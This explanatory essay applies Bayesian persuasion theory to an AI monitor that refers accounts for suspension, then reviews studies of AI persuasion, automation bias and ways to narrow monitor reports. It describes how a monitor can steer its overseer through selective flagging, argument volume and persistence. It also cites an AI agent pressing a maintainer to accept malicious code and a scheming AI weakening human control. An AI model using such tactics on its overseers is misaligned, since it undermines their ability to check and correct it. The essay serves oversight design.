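Their model has a sender, who wants a particular decision, and a receiver, who makes it. Both start with the same prior belief, which assigns a probability to each way the facts might be. The sender chooses a test, which sets the probability of each result for each way the facts might be. The receiver sees both the test he chose and its result, uses Bayes' rule to update her prior belief to a posterior belief, and takes the action that is best for her given that posterior. The sender cannot falsify the result, so he can influence her only through his choice of test, which he makes before he knows the result.

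In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty but convicts 60% of defendants, because the prosecutor has chosen investigations that produce just enough evidence to convict some innocent people.

A rational receiver's posteriors must average out to her prior, which is also why silence from a working monitor reassures the officer. Summing over the reports *r* that she might receive about an account,

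Σ P(*r*) × P(abusive | *r*) = P(abusive).

Economists call a set of posteriors Bayes plausible if they average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rationality imposes no other limit, because some test will produce any Bayes-plausible set. The supplier therefore cannot make the officer more suspicious on average, but it can choose how her suspicion is spread across the accounts.

### The suspension example in full

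As before, the officer knows that 300 of the 1,000 referred accounts are abusive. Without a report she suspends none, because 30% is below her threshold of 50%. If the monitor identified the abusive accounts perfectly, she would suspend those 300.

The supplier can earn more with a looser test. Say the monitor flags every account that meets a published criterion, such as sharing an address or a payment card with a banned account. All 300 abusive accounts meet the criterion, and so does a fraction *q* of the 700 innocent ones. By Bayes' rule,

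P(abusive | flag) = 300 / (300 + 700*q*).

The probability that a flagged account is abusive is at least ½ as long as *q* is no more than 3/7. At exactly 3/7, the monitor flags 300 innocent accounts along with the 300 abusive ones. A flagged account then has a 50% chance of being abusive, so the officer suspends all 600. She leaves the other 400 alone because the lack of a flag proves them innocent.

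| What the monitor reports | Abusive accounts suspended | Innocent accounts suspended | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| A flag on the 300 abusive accounts only | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A flag on 300 abusive and 300 innocent accounts | 300 | 300 | 700 |

No test could produce more than 600 suspensions. The officer's posteriors average 30%, and she suspends only when her posterior is 50% or more, so 0.5 × P(suspend) can be at most 0.3, and P(suspend) at most 0.6. (A stricter officer would lower this ceiling.)

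Kamenica and Gentzkow reach the same number with a graph, and their method also works when the receiver has more than two options. The graph shows the supplier's payoff against the officer's belief that an account is abusive. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 50% and 1 from there upward. The concave closure is the lowest curve that never dips below this graph and never bends upward. Here it rises in a straight line from a payoff of 0 at a belief of 0% to a payoff of 1 at a belief of 50%, then stays flat. Its height at the officer's prior is the most the supplier can expect, which is 0.6 for a prior of 30%.

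The graph also shows where the extra suspensions come from. By clearing 400 accounts completely, the monitor lowers the officer's suspicion of each by 30 percentage points. The supplier loses nothing by this, because the officer was not going to suspend those accounts anyway. The same total suspicion, spread over the other 600 accounts, raises each by 20 points, just enough to reach her threshold for suspending an account.

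### Who pays for the steering

Each report in this example is a single bit, which is enough to control a yes-or-no decision, and longer reports would not help the supplier. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can achieve a result with elaborate messages can also achieve it with recommendations that the receiver follows. A company that cut its monitor's output to one bit per account would therefore not reduce this supplier's influence.

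Publishing the rule wouldn't help either, because the officer already knows it. She also knows that half of the flagged accounts are innocent, and she can guess why the supplier chose the rule. She suspends anyway because, given a flag, she has no better option. A supplier that hid the rule could do more damage, but it can get 600 suspensions without hiding anything. The supplier can also get almost the same result without leaving her exactly undecided at 50%. If the monitor flagged 299 innocent accounts instead of 300, each flagged account would be slightly more likely than not to be abusive, and she would prefer to suspend all 599.

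By her own standard the officer loses nothing, because she makes the right decision about 700 accounts, as many as if she had ignored the monitor. Its reports change 600 of her decisions, but their value to her is zero by the formula for V in the argument about usefulness. A report must be able to change a decision to be useful, but even changing many decisions doesn't guarantee that it is. A rational receiver who knows the rule cannot expect to lose by hearing a report, since she could always disregard it. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms real receivers, this suggests that they are not fully rational.

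Her 50% threshold treats a wrongful suspension and a missed abuser as equally bad. She makes 300 mistakes with or without the flags, so an audit that measured only her accuracy would find no difference. But the flags change who is harmed. All 300 mistakes are abusive accounts that stay open when she doesn't have the flags, and innocent customers who lose their accounts when she does. The people whom the abusers would have defrauded are better off with the flags, and the innocent customers are worse off.

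Since each flag barely persuades the officer, even a little evidence of her own would improve her decisions. Suppose she has a quick check that clears a third of innocent accounts and never clears an abusive one. Of the 600 flagged accounts, she clears 100 and suspends 500, which raises the number of accounts she is right about to 800. But a supplier that knew about the check could loosen the criterion until the monitor flagged 450 innocent accounts. The check would clear 150 of these, leaving 300 innocent and 300 abusive accounts, and she would again suspend 600 and be right about 700. The ceiling applies to all her evidence combined, so a fixed and predictable check protects her only until the supplier adjusts to it.

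### All-or-nothing decisions

The supplier gains because the officer's decision jumps from one outcome to the other at a threshold. Suppose that instead of suspending accounts, she cut each account's message allowance in proportion to her suspicion. With no report, all 1,000 accounts would lose 30% of their allowance. With the supplier's preferred flags, 600 accounts would lose half and the rest nothing. With a perfect report, 300 accounts would lose all of it. The total restriction equals 300 full suspensions in each case, so a supplier paid for the total would gain nothing by choosing one test over another. The supplier could still affect which customers she restricted, and this matters if someone has a grudge against one of them.

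In Little's view, this dependence on thresholds is as important as the model's better-known assumptions. He adds that the sender needs a good idea of the receiver's prior belief and of how sure she must be before she acts. If the company's officers differ widely in strictness, or keep their standards to themselves, the supplier faces something closer to the gradual case. But a supplier that had seen a year of one officer's decisions could probably estimate her threshold quite well.

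### What happens when nothing binds the sender

The supplier's success depends on its promise to follow the criterion it chose. It must leave 400 accounts unflagged, although it would earn more if it could flag some of those too. If nothing held it to the promise, it would flag all 1,000 accounts, and the officer would ignore the flags, as she would any recommendation that never varies. Economists call communication without such a commitment cheap talk, because messages cost nothing to send and the sender can choose any of them whatever the facts are.

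Cheap talk can still be informative if sender and receiver want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a receiver who must act on it. The sender in effect divides the possible numbers into ranges and reports only which range the true one falls in. Suppose the officer suspends abusive accounts for a number of days equal to the severity of the offence, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The monitor's designers share the officer's aims but would like every suspension to be 10 days longer. If she took exact figures at face value, they would have the monitor add 10 to each, and she would learn to subtract it. Two broad grades can work. If "minor" means below 30 and "serious" means above, she will suspend for 15 days or 65 days, the average of each range. At a severity of exactly 30, the designers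 want 40 days, so both options are 25 days off. Below 30 they prefer the 15-day suspension and above 30 the 65-day one, so they have no reason to misreport. With this much disagreement, any scale with three or more grades would give them a reason to misreport.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can commit to a test gains at least as much as he would from any other form of communication with a rational receiver. The supplier therefore cannot get more than 600 suspensions under any arrangement, and it would get none if it could not commit to a test.

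They defend the assumption of commitment with real cases. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers who want to publish in a major journal must register a trial before enrolling anyone. Little finds the assumption a stretch for most conversations between people but more reasonable for a durable institution. The assumption can fit an AI monitor unusually well, because software can apply one rule to every account and remote attestation can let an outsider confirm that the approved version is running. Attestation is normally a safeguard against a dishonest supplier, but in this example it would also give the supplier the credibility it needs to steer a rational officer.

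### Evidence that the receiver can verify

A monitor with no fixed rule might still be unable to lie, if it can send only evidence that the officer can check herself. It could then mislead her only by leaving things out. Kamenica and Gentzkow allow for this too. If the receiver knows which test the sender ran, the sender gains nothing by concealing results, because the receiver will take any omission into account.

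Little's explanation concerns a sender who has simply observed the facts. Suppose the account's history gives a score between 0 and 1, where higher scores favour suspension and all scores are equally likely. If the monitor showed the officer only scores above ½, she would take a missing score to be ¼ on average. The supplier would then want the monitor to show a score of 0.4 too, because it looks worse for the customer than a missing score. Showing more scores lowers the average she assigns to a missing one, so the supplier would want to show still lower scores, until the monitor shows everything. This argument requires the officer to know that the monitor has the history. If some accounts have no history on file, the supplier can omit a clean record and let her think the account is one of them.

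Commitment therefore gives the officer more information than cheap talk would when she cannot verify what the monitor reports, but less information when she can. In the verifiable case, the supplier would otherwise have to reveal everything, and commitment lets it choose a vague test instead. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, used this contrast to test the theory in a laboratory experiment. Their subjects responded to commitment broadly as the theory predicts, but some senders showed what the researchers call commitment blindness. They revealed too much when information was verifiable and too little when it was not, in effect failing to use their power to commit. This suggests that the ceiling overstates what a typical human sender would achieve, though a supplier could compute the best rule instead of relying on intuition.

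### Partly credible commitment

Real promises are only partly binding. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, modelled a sender who announces a reporting rule that governs the report only with some probability. Otherwise, he sees the facts and sends whatever message suits him. The receiver cannot tell whether the message she gets followed the rule.

In the accounts example, suppose the monitor follows its published rule with probability *c*, and otherwise the supplier interferes and flags the account regardless. If *c* is 80%, interference alone flags about 140 innocent accounts. The supplier can compensate by publishing a stricter rule, under which the monitor flags only 2/7 of the innocent accounts it handles properly, or 160 of 560. The total number of innocent accounts flagged is still 300, and the officer still suspends 600 accounts. Little makes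 the general point that a sender who might break his promise can compensate by promising to lie less.

The compensation has a limit. When *c* falls to 4/7, or about 57%, interference alone produces all 300 wrongly flagged accounts, so the published rule must be perfect. If *c* falls any further, each flag indicates less than a 50% chance of abuse even under a perfect rule, and the officer suspends nobody. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust, and they prove that one can occur whenever commitment has a conflict of interest to overcome. They also find that it rarely occurs when credibility is very close to complete. Slight doubt about whether the monitor follows its rule is therefore unlikely to protect anyone from steering, but somewhat more doubt can suddenly make the monitor useless to everyone.

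Doubt about whether a report has been tampered with can also help the receiver. In the paper's main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The firm initially thinks the economy is 50% likely to be good. It will invest heavily if the report raises that probability to at least 75%, stay out if the report lowers it to 25% or less, and make a small investment if it falls in between. When the bank is fully independent, the leader orders a vague report that never reveals the state of the economy for certain, and the firm's expected profit is ¼, the same as with no report. When there is a one-in-three chance that the leader will interfere, a vague report is no longer convincing. The leader then does best by ordering a report that reveals the truth whenever there is no interference, and the firm's expected profit rises to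 ⅓.

The duty officer does not benefit in this way. Under the supplier's preferred rule, she is right about 700 accounts whether *c* is 100% or 57%. The firm gains because its middle option, the small investment, had given the leader a reason to keep some bad news vague. The officer has only two options and already knows for certain that an unflagged account is innocent, so the supplier has no bad news left to reveal.

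### Totals and repetition as substitutes for commitment

The officer may be able to count the monitor's flags but not inspect how it chooses accounts. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) studied when such a count is enough to make an announced rule credible. In their model, the sender can depart from the rule as long as the overall proportion of each message stays the same. A sender who doesn't care which cases the receiver acts on gains nothing by swapping one for another, so every rule is credible. A supplier that earns the same fee for every suspension is in this position. With a count of 600 flags, the officer would have as much reason to act on them as if the rule were binding, although the supplier's indifference is a rather weak reason to trust it.

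This trust can collapse if the sender cares which cases get which report. In an example with the same proportions, Lin and Liu imagine a dealer whose cars are 30% good and 70% bad. He would pass 60% of them if he could commit to a test, but he prefers to keep the good ones. He could fail every good car and pass bad ones in their place without changing how many pass. Buyers foresee this and buy nothing. A supplier that also received money from abusive customers would have the same reason to swap cases, and an officer who knew about the money would ignore its flags.

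Repeated reporting can also support a sender's credibility. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) proves that a sender who reports repeatedly can sustain the payoffs of persuasion with partial commitment, even though the receiver gets no feedback. A monitor that reports every night may therefore be persuasive even if nobody has formally committed it to a reporting rule.

### Language models as senders

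A supplier might not have to work out the best rule itself. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes a training environment built from the theory. One language model plays the sender and tries to move another model's opinion on a debated claim. The sender is rewarded for how much better it does than if the receiver had acted on its prior belief alone. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 persuaded the receiver considerably more than weaker ones did. After reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, a small model with 3 billion parameters became comparable to much larger ones. Its skill also carried over to receivers it had not trained against.

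This makes the concern about rewarding a monitor for accepted referrals more concrete, because Cheng and You used a very similar reward. However, their experiment differs from the theory in an important way. Kamenica and Gentzkow's receiver is protected from losing out because it knows the rule by which the sender chooses its messages. In training, Cheng and You's receiving model was given the message, the prior and its own payoffs, but not that rule. To check that the model was a reasonable stand-in for a person, Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 transcripts, and the reviewers mostly found its changes of opinion sensible. But the reviewers were judging a model's responses to persuasion, and no sender was trying to persuade them.

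## How much AI advice moves human decisions

The ceiling of 600 suspensions applies to an officer who knows the monitor's rule and draws the correct conclusion from every flag. A real officer may be more stubborn or far more trusting. If she accepted every flag without thinking, the supplier could flag all 1,000 accounts and get 1,000 suspensions. We therefore need experiments to learn how far people follow AI advice. Researchers have measured changes of opinion after a conversation, donations of real money, and failures to notice a machine's mistakes. A large effect on one of these measures does not guarantee a large effect on another.

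### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who had strong reason to persuade well, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned participants to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control conversation with a chatbot about a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

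The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers to professionals. One group was the best performers in a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. Another was debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose which proposals everyone would argue about, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

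| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved agreement by about 13 points. In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average.

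A 13-point shift on a rating scale changes a decision only if it carries the person past their threshold for acting, so it is not equivalent to a 13-point change in the probability of a decision. If an alert raised the duty officer's suspicion of an account from 40% to 53%, she would suspend it, but if it raised her suspicion from 20% to 33%, she would still leave the account alone. The effect on her decisions depends on how many accounts lie just below her threshold. The experiments also had a result closer to a decision. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

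### What makes AI persuasive

To try to close the gap, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After two four-hour sessions, these debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

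Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed worked much better. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. With both limits in place, the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

The restriction also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

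These results do not establish that the number of claims explains the whole effect, because the restriction changed both the length and the speed of the replies. The researchers also cannot tell why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. This last possibility should worry the designers of a monitor most, because an alert could then persuade the officer with ten weak but true facts about an account.

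*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study by an overlapping team, investigated what makes AI models persuasive, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Models instructed to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the participant's views and background added less than one point.

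Training for persuasion helped more, at least with freely available models. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change a listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The listeners were people, not other models as in Cheng and You's study. A supplier with a record of which alerts officers had accepted could apply the same method to a monitor.

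Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The instruction to provide facts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% in a 2025 version of GPT-4o. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the added persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A rule that a monitor must report only the truth might therefore reduce its persuasive power very little, and the supplier in the suspension example does not need false reports either.

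The researchers also tested two of the models with a fixed 200-word message instead of a conversation, on the same kind of issue. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for one model and 52% more persuasive for the other, which implies the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. Most alerts are more like the fixed message than a conversation. If the company added a chat window for questioning the monitor, the officer might find mistakes she would otherwise miss, but the monitor would also have more opportunities to persuade her.

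### From opinions to actions

An officer acts on her opinion of an account, so experiments that record what people do are more relevant to her. In the fourth experiment of the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

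Much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. People who donated gave about 13 pence more on average after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, but the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher. Suspending an account is an all-or-nothing decision, so it is more like choosing whether to give than choosing how much. The threefold advantage in money raised is therefore a poor guide to how many more accounts a persuasive monitor could get suspended.

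*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a further study from the group, found that conversations with AI also affected a yes-or-no action, increasing the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But it found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. A company testing its monitor therefore could not assume that officers' decisions had changed just because they said an alert had changed their minds.

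The effects on opinion also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the debating experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading does little to help a customer whose account the officer suspends minutes after reading an alert. Delaying serious decisions by a day or two might change very little, because the 2025 study found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

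### Accepting advice that nobody argued for

A monitor can also mislead the officer without any attempt at persuasion if she has stopped checking. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that an automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. When the pilots had the information they needed to catch the error, they still went wrong about 55% of the time.

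The officer could make both kinds of mistake in account review. She might overlook a fraudulent account because the monitor did not refer it, or suspend an innocent one because the monitor did. The 55% figure cannot be applied to her, because the studies predate language models and a pilot must fly the aircraft while checking the instruments, whereas an officer can usually put a case aside. The studies are still relevant to her because they show that people who had the evidence on the screen, and professional training in how to read it, did not always use it.

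More recent work on a different task suggests the same conclusion. Researchers have begun to test whether people can detect sabotage in research, such as flaws an AI system might deliberately introduce. Based on two such studies published in 2026, *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) concludes that people seem quite bad at it, even with help from a language model.

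People sometimes have good reason to accept a machine's output without checking it. Suppose the company bought a better monitor, and 990 of every 1,000 accounts it referred really were abusive. At ten minutes a review, the officer would find one mistake for about every 17 hours of work. If she had other duties, she might reasonably decide to check only the cases that looked odd. The ten innocent customers would object, and so would a security engineer, because an officer who no longer looked closely could miss a fault or an attack that changed the monitor's behaviour.

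The World Economic Forum article argues that relying on AI also erodes people's ability to check it, because the AI now does the work that kept them in practice. For example, a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become less able to notice a strategic omission. This is plausible, but the article doesn't measure how fast such skills decline. If they do decline, an officer's performance in her first month would overstate how well she protects customers in her third year. The proposed remedy is regular practice without the system, just as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. For the duty officer, this could mean reviewing a batch of accounts each week before seeing any alerts.

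### When a reviewer pushes back

An officer who doubts an alert might ask the monitor to justify it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study that Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, examines what happens when professionals ask an AI to justify its answers. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick had 72 Boston Consulting Group employees use GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and choose one for investment. They recorded all 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetoric in the model's replies.

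When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually supported it with more statistics. When they challenged it further, the model apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but it didn't change the recommendation. If they still objected, it appealed more widely to its own credibility, to logic and to the consultant's feelings. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". A reply might first agree with the consultant's assessment and still end with the original conclusion. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the model also produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. This fits the finding that AI is most persuasive when it makes many claims.

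The study supports the warning that a monitor's defence of its own alert is not an independent check. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI system criticise the first one's output. But his account gives no figure for how many consultants changed their minds, or how many made a worse recommendation than they would have alone, so the study documents the model's replies rather than their effect on decisions.

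The accounts also differ on the number of participants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. Both numbers could be right if 72 of the 244 consultants tried to check the model's output, and Walsh does describe the 72 as people who attempted this. In that case, more than two-thirds of the consultants never challenged the model in a way the researchers counted, which might matter more to an employer than how the model responded to the rest.

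The commentator Stephen Downes further objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and models have changed a great deal since then. He also doubts that the investment task had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that defends its choice may be doing what a business student would do when challenged by a professor. This second objection is more serious. An officer should want a monitor to persist when it is right about an account, since a monitor that changed its answer whenever it was questioned would be useless. Persistence is harmful only when the monitor is wrong, and researchers can distinguish harmful persistence from useful persistence only by testing cases with known answers.

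### Why people reject good advice

People also ignore machines that are right, a tendency economists and psychologists call algorithm aversion. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, cite a good deal of evidence for it. In one study they list, doctors tended to explain away disagreements between an AI system's recommendation and their own judgment. In another, drivers were less likely to follow AI recommendations that contradicted their past experience or what their peers did. In a third, employees trusted feedback less once they knew it came from AI.

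Li and colleagues offer a theory of when a decision-maker will accept advice she initially disagrees with. Suppose the officer thinks an account is innocent and the monitor recommends suspending it. The monitor may have detected something she overlooked, such as a payment card shared with a banned account. Or both may have seen the same logins from three countries, which the monitor rates as more serious than she does. Under the theory, pointing out an overlooked fact always persuades her, but a different interpretation of the same facts persuades her only if she is poor enough at interpreting them herself.

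Hiding the monitor's reasons can therefore make it more persuasive. Suppose the officer would think abuse 70% likely if she knew she had overlooked something, and 40% likely if she knew the monitor had only weighed the facts differently. If she sees the reasons, she suspends the account only in the first case. If she sees only the recommendation and considers the two explanations equally likely, she thinks abuse 55% likely and suspends the account in both cases. The possibility of a strong reason makes her more willing to act on a recommendation backed by a weak one, much as the 300 abusive accounts in the supplier's preferred test make the flags on 300 innocent accounts more credible.

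With these numbers, hiding the reasons lowers her accuracy from 65% to 55%. Li and colleagues show that hiding them can instead improve her decisions if she also cares about her reputation. Skilled officers tend to trust their own interpretation, so less skilled ones may reject good advice to look skilled. When the reasons are hidden, skilled officers are more willing to follow the monitor, so following it no longer makes an officer look incompetent. This result depends on the monitor's recommendations being informative and honest. Someone who had tuned the monitor to get more suspensions would also benefit from hiding the reasons.

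Knowing that advice comes from a machine does not reliably protect people from being swayed by it, however. Hackenburg and colleagues, in the debating study, cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The setting may explain why the employees, by contrast, trusted AI feedback less. They also worried that AI would replace them, whereas someone reading a political message has no job at stake. A duty officer may also fear for her job, and may then reject correct alerts as well as slanted ones.

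A person has also resisted pressure from an AI outside the laboratory. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, an AI agent pressed the human maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agent was not a monitor and had no record of giving the maintainer good advice, so the refusal is better evidence of how people treat strangers than of how they treat an adviser they have come to trust.

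Persuasion can also fail because, as Levy and colleagues mention, a bad argument for a decision might make the decision-maker more suspicious than no argument at all. A monitor that argued too hard for a suspension could make the officer distrust its later alerts, including the accurate ones.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Two officers with the same approval rate, whether 100% or lower, may differ greatly in how carefully they check accounts. Suppose the monitor refers 1,000 accounts and is right about 950. One officer investigates every account and rejects the 50 mistaken referrals. A second officer barely reads the alerts and rejects 50 accounts at random to look diligent. Both approve 95% of referrals, but the second officer rejects, on average, only two or three of the mistaken ones, along with about 47 correct ones.

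When mistakes are rare, it is even harder to tell from approval rates whether people check what an AI proposes. AI agents working on a user's computer often ask for permission before certain steps. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads them all and blocks the dangerous one approves 99.9% of them, while a user who clicks without reading approves 100%. That difference is too small to notice in an ordinary usage report, but approving the dangerous request may cause the user to lose her files.

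Changes in the rate are ambiguous too. If the duty officer's approvals rose from 80% to 95% over a year, the monitor might have become more accurate, the supplier might have stopped sending borderline cases, the officer might have stopped checking, or the alerts might have become more persuasive. A high rate of overrides is equally hard to interpret, because an officer who distrusts machines may override correct advice.

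Planting referrals that the company knows to be wrong can separate these explanations, provided that a comparison group of officers judges the same accounts from the records alone. The harmful influence of a wrong recommendation to suspend is then

P(suspend | innocent, recommendation to suspend) − P(suspend | innocent, no recommendation).

The comparison group matters because people also make mistakes without AI advice. If officers suspend 10% of innocent accounts when they have only the records, and 35% when they also see an alert with arguments for suspension, the alert is responsible for 25 percentage points of the error rate. The remaining 10 would have occurred without it.

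A third group of officers, shown a flag with no argument, could separate persuasion from automation bias. If they suspended 25% of the innocent accounts, 15 points of the effect would come from the flag alone and another 10 from the argument. The company would need a different remedy for each, because plainer wording might remove the 10 points from the argument but would not affect the 15 from the flag.

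The experiment should also measure how much correct advice helps. Suppose officers suspend 60% of abusive accounts from the records alone and 90% when the monitor correctly recommends it, a gain of 30 percentage points. If a wrongful suspension and a missed abuser are equally bad, the monitor does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 55% of its referrals are wrong. Some undue influence can therefore be acceptable when the advice is useful enough. This calculation assumes that nobody is choosing which accounts the monitor gets wrong.

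Levy and colleagues propose a closely related test. It would compare the choices people make on a difficult question when an AI system argues for the correct answer with those they make when it argues for an incorrect one. The question must be too hard for people to answer confidently alone, which researchers could ensure by, for example, giving them more documents than they can read in the time available. The researchers would also ask participants how suspicious they were, since a more aggressive system might persuade some people and alert others. So far, Levy and colleagues have tried their design only with language models in all the roles.

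Comparing them would show how much the choice between two reports affects the decision, which is the size of the influence channel as defined earlier. Adding people who decide without AI would show how much of the difference comes from good advice helping and how much from bad advice misleading. An officer who depends on the monitor may judge poorly without it, but that unaided judgment still gives the company a baseline.

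If half the recommendations in the experiment were planted errors, officers would soon notice and trust the monitor less than they do at work. If only one in 100 were, the test would be more realistic but slower. To estimate a difference of 25 percentage points to within about 10 points either way, the company would need roughly 120 judgments of planted errors and about as many unaided judgments. At one planted error per 100 referrals, that would take about 12,000 referrals. It would take somewhat more if a few officers made all the decisions, because one person's mistakes tend to resemble each other. The software would also have to intercept each wrongful suspension before it affected a customer.

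### From short conversations to months of use

The best-measured effects concern members of the public who discussed politics with a stranger for 15 minutes. A duty officer, by contrast, works with one monitor for months on questions that usually have a right answer, and her employer can hold her responsible for mistakes. There is no sound way to convert a 13-point shift on an opinion scale into a number of extra suspensions.

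Several of the differences should make her harder to persuade. She can look up an account's payment history, whereas participants in a short chat had little chance to verify dozens of claims about public policy. She also knows her subject. In the debating study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people with relatively good knowledge of the issue and 7.0 points among those with less. But this difference is modest and concerns the AI's lead rather than its total effect, so a few years of training might protect the officer less than her employer expects.

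Other differences could make the officer easier to influence. Participants had no reason to trust their partner, while she may have seen the monitor prove right hundreds of times. Levy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that imitated this history on a small scale, in which a chatbot gave good advice on three cybersecurity tasks and then bad advice on two more. Months of good advice could create much stronger trust. If the company increased her workload because the monitor seemed reliable, she would also have less time to examine each alert. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect of a single one.

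Long use could also teach her when the monitor tends to be right or wrong, but only if she learns how her decisions turned out. She sees a mistake when a wrongly suspended customer appeals successfully, but if the customer moves to another service instead, she may count the suspension as another success for the monitor. Where appeals are rare, her confidence in it could grow even if its accuracy fell.

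Without direct measurements, Levy and colleagues asked eight experts how much a scheming AI would raise the chance that someone makes a decision that weakens human control of AI. The estimates averaged 20 to 30 percentage points across five scenarios, but the experts disagreed widely. A company would learn more about its own officers by planting wrong recommendations in the monitor's output during their first month with it and again after a year. If the wrong recommendations swayed the officers more the second time, the cause might be lost skill or greater trust. Having the officers also review a batch of accounts without the monitor both times would help show which.

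## Limiting what a monitor may say and what it gains by saying it

If a test with planted errors showed that the monitor's arguments were swaying the duty officer, her company could make the alerts too short to contain an argument. Or it could keep the alerts as they are and change what the monitor and its supplier gain from a suspension. Researchers have worked out versions of both remedies, mostly for far more capable AI systems.

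### Narrower reports

The simplest limits restrict the form of a report. Each one reduces the monitor's leeway, but the monitor can still choose which accounts to flag.

| Limit | Influence it removes or reduces | Influence it leaves, besides the choice of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary, such as "spam", "fraud" or "threat" | Framing, flattery, long lists of claims | The choice of label |
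| Template with set fields | Order, and omission of facts that have a field | Fields that call for judgment |
| One bit per account | All argument and detail | The officer's trust in the bit |
| Fixed reporting schedule | The choice of moment within a day | Holding an account back for a later report |
| Neutral rewriting by another system | Slanted wording, codes hidden in synonyms | The selection of facts |

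Experimental evidence supports limiting how much a monitor may say. In the debating study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost its lead over coached human debaters once the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. A one-word label should persuade even less, although it may be enough for an officer who already trusts the monitor.

How much a template limits a monitor depends on which fields the monitor fills in itself. If ordinary software copies the account's age, complaints and past sanctions from the records, the monitor cannot leave out a shopkeeper's clean history. A "severity" field leaves some leeway, because the monitor has to judge what to enter.

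A fixed schedule might deliver every alert at nine in the morning, sorted by account number, so that none arrives in the last minutes of a shift. But the company would want an exception for emergencies, since a thief can empty a pensioner's savings before nine. If the monitor decides what counts as an emergency, it controls the timing again. It would have less control if ordinary software applied a rule, such as immediately forwarding any alert about a transfer above a set amount.

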